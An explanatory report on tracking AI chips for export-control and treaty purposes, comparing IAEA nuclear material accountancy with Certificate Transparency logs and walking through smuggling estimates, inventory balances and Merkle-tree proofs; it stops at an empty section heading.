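# Nuclear material accountancy and transparency logs as models for tracking AI chips

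## Why AI chips might need accounts, and three ways a record can fail

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the main examples. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed a chip registry, a record of which AI chips exist, who holds each one and where the holder says it is. Two systems from other fields offer models for such a registry: the accounts that states keep of their nuclear material, and the tamper-evident public logs that browsers use to check website certificates.

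AI chips are far more powerful than the processors in cars and household appliances. Some gaming processors come close in power but exchange data with one another more slowly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, draw a firmer boundary using the criteria in United States export controls: a chip's total performance, its performance density, and whether the seller markets it for data centres.

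### Why chips matter by the thousand

A single AI chip is just an expensive component. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk put the price of the chips then in common use at $10,000 to $40,000 each. Chips become important in large numbers because the largest AI models do not fit on one. Developers cable thousands of chips together in one building and divide the work of training among them.

However, Scher and Thiergart warn that a large training run could be split across sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, because methods for training across distant sites keep improving. They also doubt that investigators could reliably find secret data centres, though a search might work for sites of more than 50,000 chips. A hidden site between those sizes could therefore contribute to a large training run without being found. This is one reason they would track chips instead of looking for buildings.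 Another is that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so a registrar could start counting chips as they leave the factory.

Any such count must cover a large total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that the leading designers' chips add up to 20 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips. A hidden site of 5,000 H100s would hold one four-thousandth of that capacity.

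### Two purposes of tracking

The more immediate purpose is to enforce export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) why the rules are hard to enforce. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but foreign factories make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert it. BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional checks overseas. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told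 AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export.

The other purpose is still hypothetical. If governments ever agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to provide it, using the United States and China as their example. Each country declares its chips and lets the other confirm where they are. It then accounts for what the chips have been doing, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This can't rule out a forbidden run if a country has many undeclared chips, because the hours on those chips are never counted.

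These purposes set very different standards. Feldgoise considers it impossible to prevent smuggling completely, and describes the aim of enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings. A registry with gaps could still help by giving investigators a list of chips that are not where they should be. A treaty would need a registry that includes nearly every chip, and a state might be prepared to spend billions of dollars to keep chips out of it.

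### What exists in late 2026

Manufacturers already mark AI chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. A chip registry, as the Asterisk article describes it, would list each number with the chip's owner, update the list whenever the chip changed hands, and record chips that break or go out of service. A government agency would most likely run the registry, but an international body, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do so. *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance* describes a register of owners as core to many proposals for governing AI through its hardware.

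No government or international body is known to run a chip registry. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged a registry of ownership and location highly feasible and estimated that it would take less than a year to develop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated chip registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The obstacles are mostly political and organisational. Somebody has to make holders in many countries report their chips, and millions of chips are already in use.

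The closest existing system is run by a chip vendor. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on November 30 that Nvidia requires "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to prove where their GPUs are by using its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that cloud providers in that region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The programme may well produce useful data, but Nvidia both sells the chips and keeps the record, and outsiders have to trust Nvidia about what the record contains.

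Public requirements were still only proposals as of December 3. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that, if regulators adopt location checks, a single entity should know the intended location of every chip covered, even after several changes of owner. That entity would in effect keep a chip registry. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry some means of detecting diversion. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) noted that the act was still being negotiated within the annual defence bill in mid-November. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China.

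### How many chips go astray

Tavenner's October article cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is consistent with *Diversion and resale* (2026), an April report by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI. The report's median estimate for the two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to about 1.09 million.

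Nobody counted those chips, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, its researchers listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public. These total roughly 157,000 chips and range from a case involving a student and six chips to one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and about 80,000. The researchers then lowered the total to account for allegations that may prove false and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for smuggling that nobody noticed. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the probable number of grey-market vendors by the probable sales of each, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The export method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, which is higher than the number of chips because many of the smuggled ones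 are newer and faster than the H100.

Most of the uncertainty comes from one input, the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent. Leaving the other adjustments aside, 157,000 known chips would imply a total of about 196,000 if 80 percent of smuggling is detected, and almost 1.6 million if 10 percent is. The count of known chips is also uncertain. Prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China.

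Other estimates are of the same order. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the two-year total at 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS method. It seems safe to say that smuggling is large. Better accounts might settle whether the total is 200,000 chips or a million, but more modelling probably will not.

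### Two models for a registry

Nuclear material accountancy means keeping accounts of nuclear material, reporting them, and having someone independent verify them. States keep the accounts and report in confidence to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The system's strength is that IAEA inspectors visit the facilities and compare the reports with what they find. Ansari likens a chip registry to this practice, and notes that the IAEA supplements accounts and inspections with remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery.

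An append-only log is a list to which its operator can add entries. If anyone changes or deletes an old entry, cryptography lets outsiders detect it without having to trust the operator. Web browsers rely on public logs like this to expose certificates that authenticate the wrong website. Ansari mentions a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues to record chip serial numbers using a related technology, a blockchain. None of this involves an inspector, and the cryptography protects the entries whatever they describe.

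### Three ways a record can fail

Suppose a registry lists chip 4711 in a data centre in Malaysia. A regulator who relies on the registry can go wrong in three ways.

A record can fail because somebody has rewritten it. *Record integrity* means that nobody has altered or removed an entry since it was made. Suppose the data centre's owner sells chip 4711 to a smuggler in June. In August, a week before an inspection, an accomplice with access to the database changes the old entry to show that the chip was scrapped in February. The inspector's list no longer includes chip 4711, so the inspector finds every chip on the list and does not notice that one is missing. To preserve integrity, the registrar must record each sale or scrapping as a new entry and leave the old one in place.

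*Correctness* means that an entry matches the physical world. An entry can fail this test even if nobody has altered it. Chip 4711 may never have reached Malaysia because the owner lied on the first day, or it may have arrived and later left without anyone reporting the move. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, describes a discrepancy of this type at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites, in Malaysia and elsewhere, came to about 86,000. The gap came to light only because somebody compared paperwork with equipment. The missing 50,000 are not proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

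Finally, some chips may have no entry at all. *Completeness* means nothing that should have been declared is missing from the record. Suppose chip 4712 left the same factory on the same day, but nobody registered it. Every entry in the registry could be original and true while chip 4712 runs in a building that is on no inspector's list. Checking the entries will never find it, so a regulator needs another source to compare with the registry, such as factory output or customs data. Trade statistics give an example of a gap that appears only when two records are compared. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

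A single change can affect the three properties differently. A clerk who quietly corrects a typing error in an old entry damages the record's integrity but improves its correctness. Someone who deletes the entry for chip 4711 damages both integrity and completeness, though a good system might detect the deletion. Chip 4712 was never entered, so there was no deletion to detect.

Anyone choosing a model for a chip registry therefore needs to know which of these failures each model detects. The questions are whether inspectors who count chips would notice a rewritten entry, whether a log that nobody can secretly edit helps if chip 4711 has already left Malaysia, and whether either system would lead anyone to chip 4712.

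## How nuclear material accountancy works

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) defines *accounting* as establishing how much nuclear material is present in a defined area and how that amount changes. *Accountancy* also includes the IAEA's independent verification of that accounting.

### The agreement and the national books

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The checks are meant only to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of material to weapons or unknown purposes,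 and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

The rules define when accounting for "all" nuclear material begins and ends. Ore in a mine is outside the system, and the full procedures start once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. They stop when the IAEA determines that the material is used up, too diluted to be useful, or practically impossible to recover. A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, including up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium. A chip registry would need similar rules, including when a new chip enters the accounts and what evidence is required to show that a scrapped chip no longer works.

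Each state must then set up a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). A national authority writes the rules, and plant operators usually carry them out. The IAEA handbook recommends that this authority be independent of the operators and of anyone who promotes nuclear energy. The system serves the inspectors and also helps the government detect theft. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to make full use of the national system and not to duplicate its work. How often inspectors visit depends partly on the system's quality, including its independence from the operators.

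The accounts begin with an initial report of all the nuclear material the state holds. The state must send it to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The IAEA uses the report to draw up an inventory for the whole country, and inspectors can visit any location where the report shows material. Later balances build on this inventory, so the initial report must be honest. Finding material that a state left out, perhaps in a secret facility, requires other tools.

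### Areas, measurement points and batches

States divide their nuclear sites into material balance areas because a single balance for a whole country would not be useful. Operators must be able to measure all the material that enters or leaves an area and, when necessary, determine what is inside it. According to the IAEA handbook, most facilities form a single area, while large plants that process material may need two or more. A state must report moving a drum of uranium powder across an area's boundary, but not moving it within the area.

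The boundaries are a compromise between precision and intrusion. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss but require more measurements. INFCIRC/153 also lets a state request a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can check what goes in and out without watching the process itself. Data centre owners might want a similar arrangement.

Within each area, the state and the IAEA agree on key measurement points, where operators can measure the material as it flows past or sits in storage. At a fuel plant, one point might be the scale that weighs incoming cylinders, and another the store for finished fuel. The unit of reporting is the batch, a portion of material that operators handle as one unit and describe with a single set of measurements. A batch can be a quantity of loose powder, several separate objects, or one object. A registry that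 listed each chip separately would treat each chip as its own batch.

### Three reports

After the initial report, the operator routinely prepares three forms from the plant's records and sends them to the national authority, which passes them to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*, a model text for an imaginary country called Neptune, sets out their format.

| Report | What it contains | Latest date for sending it to the IAEA |
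|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Each increase or decrease in an area, batch by batch, with its date and the sender or recipient | 30 days after the end of the month of the change |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present on the day the operator takes stock | 30 days after the stocktaking, attached to the material balance report |
| Material balance report | The opening stock, the totals of all changes, the stock that should be present, the stock found, and the difference | 30 days after the stocktaking |

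Under the monthly cycle, a shipment can go unreported for almost two months. If a plant ships uranium on June 1, its government has until July 30 to report it.

The reports give some protection against rewriting entries older than that. In the example from Section 1, an accomplice altered a chip's entry in August to show that the owner had scrapped it in February. Under the nuclear rules, a report of the scrapping would have been due by the end of March. An inspector who compared the altered ledger with the reports the IAEA already held would find a disposal that nobody had reported. States may correct their mistakes, but INFCIRC/153 requires each correction to identify the entry it changes, and the IAEA keeps an audit trail of all changes to the data. This protects record integrity as long as the IAEA can be trusted to look after its own copy, but it offers no protection against an operator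 who alters an entry before reporting it.

### One balance for a fuel plant

At intervals agreed with the IAEA, an operator takes stock and closes the balance. The calculation uses two formulas:

Book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

Material unaccounted for (MUF) = book inventory − current physical inventory

The first gives the amount that should be present, and the second compares it with the amount actually present. For example, a hypothetical plant makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 percent, meaning that 4 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The uranium arrives as a compound in cylinders. Workers turn the compound into powder, press it into pellets, load the pellets into metal rods and bundle the rods into fuel assemblies. The plant closes its balance once a year.

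| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory a year ago | 20,000 |
| Plus receipts, by the suppliers' measurements | 100,000 |
| Minus shipments of finished fuel | 97,000 |
| Minus measured waste | 500 |
| Book inventory | 22,500 |
| Minus shipper/receiver difference | 30 |
| Adjusted book inventory | 22,470 |
| Minus physical inventory now | 22,410 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **60** |

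The shipper/receiver difference arises because the plant measured 30 kg less in the cylinders than the suppliers did. To get the physical inventory, the operator counts the finished assemblies and sealed cylinders, weighs the drums of powder and trays of pellets, and estimates how much material has stuck to the inside of the equipment. The total is 60 kg less than the amount of uranium that should be in the building.

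A facility can have 60 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) even if nobody has taken any, because scales and chemical analyses have errors that accumulate over a year. MUF is negative when the operator finds more material than is recorded in the books. The IAEA handbook therefore treats MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, and not in itself as a sign of diversion. According to the handbook, MUF should be zero at a facility that holds only separate, countable items.

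### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA judges whether 60 kg is a lot by comparing it with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses during production. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent, it is an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235, because that material needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

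The invented plant's uranium reaches that threshold at 1,875 kg, because 4 percent of 1,875 is 75. The missing 60 kg is about 3 percent of a significant quantity, whereas 60 kg of plutonium would be more than seven significant quantities.

The IAEA combines these amounts with timeliness goals, which set how quickly it wants to detect a diversion. The closer a material is to being usable in a weapon, the shorter the goal. The IAEA's goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month, as it reported reminding Iran (IAEA, 2025). The customary goals are three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium like that in the invented plant.

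Reports alone are too slow for the most sensitive materials. The report of a change on the first of the month can take almost 60 days to reach Vienna, about twice the one-month goal, so inspectors must also visit often and use seals and cameras. An annual balance is frequent enough for a plant with low-enriched uranium, but not for one that handles plutonium.

No one has set a significant quantity for AI chips. The natural basis would be the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run, divided by the time that run would take. That number falls as developers learn to train with fewer chips, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little.

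### Matching shipments and receipts

Suppose the operator of the fuel plant secretly removes 1,900 kg of uranium, slightly more than one significant quantity. If the operator didn't falsify the records, MUF would rise from 60 kg to 1,960 kg. The operator could hide the increase by reporting shipments of 98,900 kg instead of 97,000 kg. The book inventory would then fall by the same amount as the physical inventory, and MUF would be 60 kg again.

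This trick fails if the customer also reports. Every inventory change report names the sending and receiving areas, so the IAEA can pair each shipment with a receipt. The invented 1,900 kg, about four extra fuel assemblies, would appear only in the sender's reports. If the customer is in another country, the operator would need an accomplice there, or perhaps the cooperation of a second government.

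Small disagreements between honest parties could hide such a mismatch. To prevent this, the receiving plant must first enter the shipper's figure, so that the two reports agree. If its own measurement differs, the plant records the difference as a separate entry, dated to the day it found it. The 30 kg in the balance above is such an entry. From these entries, the IAEA can see whether one supplier's cylinders are always a little light.

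INFCIRC/153 also requires a state to notify the IAEA before it exports more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material, a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. One effective kilogram is a kilogram of plutonium, or 625 kg of the fuel plant's uranium. Shipments to the same country within three months count together, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large one. The notice normally arrives at least two weeks before workers prepare the material for shipping, and it gives the destination and the point at which the other state takes over responsibility. Inspectors can use those two weeks to identify the material and seal it before it leaves. The importing state also gives notice, so inspectors can be present when workers unpack the material.

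At every point in a shipment of nuclear material between two states, either the exporter or the recipient is responsible for it. Responsibility passes to the recipient at a point the two states agree on, no later than when the material arrives. States that the shipment only passes through are not responsible for it. If the material will not be under IAEA safeguards at its destination, the exporter must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer within three months of accepting responsibility.

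Exported AI chips have no such chain of responsibility. The comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics in section 1 resembles the IAEA's matching, but customs officials designed those statistics for other purposes and record the value of goods, not individual servers. If sellers and buyers both had to report serial numbers, a registrar could match their reports chip by chip. A dishonest seller and buyer could still file matching false reports, as could two nuclear plants controlled by one dishonest government, so someone also has to inspect the chips or nuclear material in person.

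### What the inspectors do

IAEA inspectors begin by comparing the reports held in Vienna with the plant's own ledgers, and the ledgers with operating records such as calibration data and notes on how staff took inventory. These checks expose arithmetic errors and altered entries, but an operator who falsifies every document consistently can pass them.

They then examine the material by counting items, checking identities, weighing containers and using radiation detectors to estimate what is inside. They can also take duplicates of the plant's samples for independent analysis. The dishonest operator might, for example, replace the missing 1,900 kg with natural uranium. The drums would be there and weigh the right amount, but measuring the enrichment would reveal the substitution, because natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235.

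Inspectors cannot measure everything on every visit, so after checking a container they may close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. On the next visit they can examine the seal instead of measuring the contents again. Cameras serve a similar purpose in places such as spent-fuel stores, where a record of all movements can show that nothing has left. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge", meaning that a measurement remains valid for as long as inspectors can show that nobody has had access to the material since. INFCIRC/153 calls accountancy the measure of fundamental importance, and seals and cameras important complements to it. Seals can save a great deal of work, as can cameras, but someone must first establish what is in the container.

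Finally, inspectors verify the facility's design. The state must describe a new facility's layout, capacity and flow of material before any nuclear material enters it. The IAEA can send inspectors to compare this description with the actual plant and check whether the agreed measurement points cover every route. If a pipe or door were missing from the drawings, material could bypass the scales and the accounts would still balance.

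The state keeps considerable control over inspections. It can object to individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany them. On routine visits, inspectors may see only the records and the agreed "strategic points" of a plant. They usually give between 24 hours' and a week's notice, although they may make some visits unannounced. INFCIRC/153 also caps routine inspections of a reactor at 50 inspector-days a year, one sixth of a 300-day "man-year". For a plant handling more than five kilograms of plutonium, the cap is at least 450 inspector-days. Governments accepted inspections in 1972 on the condition that these would not burden industry or be used to learn its secrets.

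Within these limits, the IAEA decides where to concentrate its checks. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method. Analysts identify the routes by which a particular state could obtain material for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and classify each as near term (two years or less), medium term or long term (five years or more). The IAEA checks short routes and sensitive materials more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of the method to 45 states. It found that the number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all states.

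The operation is modest in size. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the work in 2025 included nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, almost 1,000 samples, more than 24,000 verified seals and nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. For 2024, the IAEA reported over 1,300 facilities and other locations and a little over 3,000 verifications, an average of just over two per location. In 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, or between four and five days per verification.

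Each year the IAEA uses this work to judge whether states' nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2024 it reached a conclusion for 175 of 190 states. The other 15 had little or no nuclear material and an outdated agreement that gives the IAEA too few rights to judge. Most conclusions cover only the material that states have declared. According to the EU (2026), the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2025 that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use.

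### When a discrepancy remains unexplained

Most discrepancies have ordinary causes, such as a typing error, a badly calibrated scale or a shipment that one side has not yet reported. The IAEA starts by asking the state to clarify its report, and inspectors can investigate the possible causes during a routine visit. The state must also send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, or if a change in the containment has unexpectedly made unauthorised removal possible.

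If the answers do not satisfy the IAEA, INFCIRC/153 allows a special inspection, which can involve extra visits or access to places and information beyond the routine limits. The IAEA must consult the state first, and the state must agree to the extra access. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration or to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the IAEA. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to act at once, without waiting for the dispute to end.

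The last step has an unusual standard of proof. The Board needs to find only that the IAEA *cannot verify* that there has been no diversion, not that a state has diverted material. This puts the burden on the state, which cannot protect itself simply by withholding evidence. The Board must give the state a reasonable chance to reassure it, but the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. The Board may then report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. If the state still does not correct the problem, the Board can also reduce or suspend the IAEA's assistance to it and call for the return of materials and equipment supplied through that assistance.

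For example, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025 because it had not cooperated with the IAEA's questions about undeclared material and activities at several sites. Military attacks hit Iranian nuclear facilities later that month, and inspectors lost access to the affected declared facilities. The Director General of the IAEA (2026) told the Board on June 8, 2026 that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Almost a year had passed since the attacks, while the IAEA's goal was to detect a diversion of such material within one month.

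Two days later the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The Board reiterated that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, and called on Iran to provide a complete inventory and full access without delay. It had still not decided when it would report to the Security Council or what the report would contain. The Board knew from the earlier accounts how much uranium inspectors had last verified, but it could not itself force Iran to let them back in.

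## How a public append-only log exposes tampering

Nuclear accountancy relies on the IAEA to keep an honest copy of the reports, but a public append-only log does not need such a trusted record-keeper. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for website certificates. Its designers were responding to a 2011 break-in in which the intruder also altered the victim's records.

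### The DigiNotar break-in

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the address. Any authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, compares this to a castle with 150 doors.

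In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. On July 1 the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on July 10 created the first false one. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed the problem was under control. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which attackers used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. Google caught the attack because it used "pinning", in which a browser accepts only certain keys for a site, but pinning is impractical for the web as a whole.

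The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar had kept its log files on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered records there, so the absence of suspicious entries did not prove that no other false certificates had been issued. Some serial numbers on the servers matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Industry rules required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected systems, including the genuine ones.

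### Who does what

Two years later, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013; RFC 6962) proposed that authorities publish their certificates in logs that anyone can read, so that website owners could look for certificates they had never requested. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021; RFC 9162) revised the specification but kept the same mathematics. The revision was "dead-on-arrival", according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), partly because it was incompatible with existing software.

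Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which serves as a receipt. The authority puts the timestamps in the finished certificate, and the main browsers refuse to load a site whose certificate has too few of them. Each of these roles could have a counterpart in a chip registry:

| Role | In Certificate Transparency | Possible counterpart for chips |
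|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Certificate authority | Chip maker, seller or owner |
| Log operator | Company or non-profit that runs a log | Registrar |
| Relying party | Browser | Buyer or inspector who relies on an entry |
| Monitor | Service that reads new entries and alerts website owners | Regulator, chip maker or researcher |
| Witness | Not part of either specification | Foreign government or other outside body that countersigns the log |

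### A tree over eight records

The logs depend on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. RFC 6962 uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

Suppose a chip registry's log has eight records, and record 3 places chip 4711 in a data centre in Malaysia. The operator arranges the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree:

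1. Hash each record separately, giving H1 to H8.
2. Hash these in neighbouring pairs. H1 and H2 give H1-2, H3 and H4 give H3-4, and so on.
3. Hash H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4, and H5-6 with H7-8 to get H5-8.
4. Hash H1-4 with H5-8 to get the root hash, a fingerprint of the whole log.

```
                    root
               /            \
           H1-4              H5-8
          /    \            /    \
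      H1-2     H3-4     H5-6     H7-8
      /  \     /  \     /  \     /  \
     H1  H2   H3  H4   H5  H6   H7  H8
```

Before hashing, the software adds a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record. The operator then signs the root hash together with the number of records and publishes both. Because of the signature, the operator cannot later deny having published that root.

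A buyer who has a copy of record 3 can now check that it is in the log without downloading the other seven. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The buyer hashes record 3 to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H3-4, combines H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4, and combines H1-4 with H5-8 to get a root. If this root equals the signed root, the log contains record 3 exactly as the buyer has it. The operator cannot cheat by sending false hashes, because they would lead to a different root.

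Each additional hash in a proof doubles the number of records the proof can cover. Three hashes are enough for eight records, ten for 1,024, and 25 for more than 33 million. A log of 20 million entries, one for each H100-equivalent estimated in section 1, would need proofs of at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, whereas the hashes of all the records would take up 640 megabytes. A real registry would have more entries than chips because every sale adds one. If each of 20 million chips had one registration and five later changes, the log would hold 120 million entries, and a proof would still need only 27 hashes.

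### New entries and altered ones

As the log grows, readers also need to know that the old records are still there. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log begins with exactly the same records as an older one.

Suppose the operator adds four records, making twelve. The new root is the hash of the old root and H9-12, the combined hash of the four new records. A reader who kept the old root needs only H9-12 to check the new one.

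If the log then grows from twelve records to sixteen, the proof contains the three hashes H1-8, H9-12 and H13-16. The reader combines H1-8 with H9-12, which should give the twelve-record root they already have. They then combine H9-12 with H13-16, and H1-8 with that result, which should give the new root. If both roots match, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first twelve records. For a log of 20 million entries, a consistency proof has at most 26 hashes.

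Suppose the accomplice from section 1 edits record 3 in August, so that chip 4711 appears to have been scrapped. This changes H3, H3-4, H1-4 and every root that covers record 3. The accomplice can recalculate all of these almost instantly, making the database internally consistent again. But an inspector who saved a signed root in June can ask for a consistency proof from that root to the current one, and the operator cannot produce a valid one. Someone with only the old root learns that a record has changed, but not which one. A monitor that kept a full copy can compare the two versions and find the original entry for Malaysia.

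This protection depends on someone outside having the old root. If the accomplice edits record 3 before anybody has obtained a root that covers it, nothing will contradict the new version. Nuclear accountancy has the same weakness, but the window for such an edit can last almost two months, whereas certificate logs typically publish a new root every few seconds.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of the log, which is called a split view. The version shown to a foreign regulator places chip 4711 in Malaysia, while the version shown to the local inspector records that the owner scrapped it. The operator only ever appends to each version, and each passes every inclusion and consistency check. The regulator and the inspector will discover the split view only if they compare roots.

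In their 2013 specification, Laurie and colleagues expected readers to do this by "gossiping", or exchanging the roots they had seen. Two conflicting signed roots would prove misconduct. But they left the method to a later document, and the 2021 revision still did not define one. According to the revision, a split view could defeat its checks, so readers had to treat each log as a trusted third party.

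Witnesses offer a more organised way to compare roots. In the design that transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes, a witness stores the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and countersigns only if the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have countersigned it.

Suppose there are 15 witnesses and readers require signatures from eight. Any two groups of eight share at least one witness. To get enough signatures for two conflicting versions of the log, the operator would need that witness to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers require 11 signatures, any two groups share at least seven witnesses, and all seven would have to be dishonest or compromised.

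The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. The article describes a network of 15 small devices called ArmoredWitness, held by custodians around the world, but one Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. In a chip registry, rival governments could each run a witness. Each government would need to trust only its own witness and require its signature, without trusting the other governments or the registrar. The witnesses would not confirm where any chip was, however, because they do not check the contents of entries.

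Witnessing is still immature. The transparency.dev witness page lists Google's development and staging witnesses and describes the production witness as still in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing and a staging witness but gives no launch date for a production one. For certificates, browser makers do much of the checking. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy includes tests that logs are append-only and "consistent from every point of view".

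### How a log differs from a blockchain

A blockchain also links its entries with hashes, and people often confuse it with a transparency log. The two differ mainly in who decides what goes in. In a transparency log, one operator accepts and orders the entries, while outsiders watch for cheating. In a blockchain, many participants follow a common procedure to agree on the next entries, so no single operator controls the record.

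This agreement is useful for a digital currency, where two people must not both receive the same coin, but it has drawbacks. In a specification for another type of log, Digital Bazaar mentions the energy that blockchains use under "proof of work", where participants compete by doing calculations, and the concentration of capital under "proof of stake", where influence depends on how much currency a participant has committed. A closed blockchain run by known members can avoid both problems, but its members must still run a shared system and agree on every update.

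A chip registry has less need for this. If a seller registers the same chip to two buyers, a regulator can see both entries and investigate, and a day's delay would rarely matter. The case for a blockchain is stronger if governments cannot agree on anyone to run the log, because a log's operator can refuse entries or shut the service down, and witnesses cannot prevent either.

A transparency log and a blockchain can also work together. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes using a public blockchain as a witness for a log of software signatures. The log holds the entries, and the blockchain helps readers confirm that they are all seeing the same root.

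### When an operator breaks a promise

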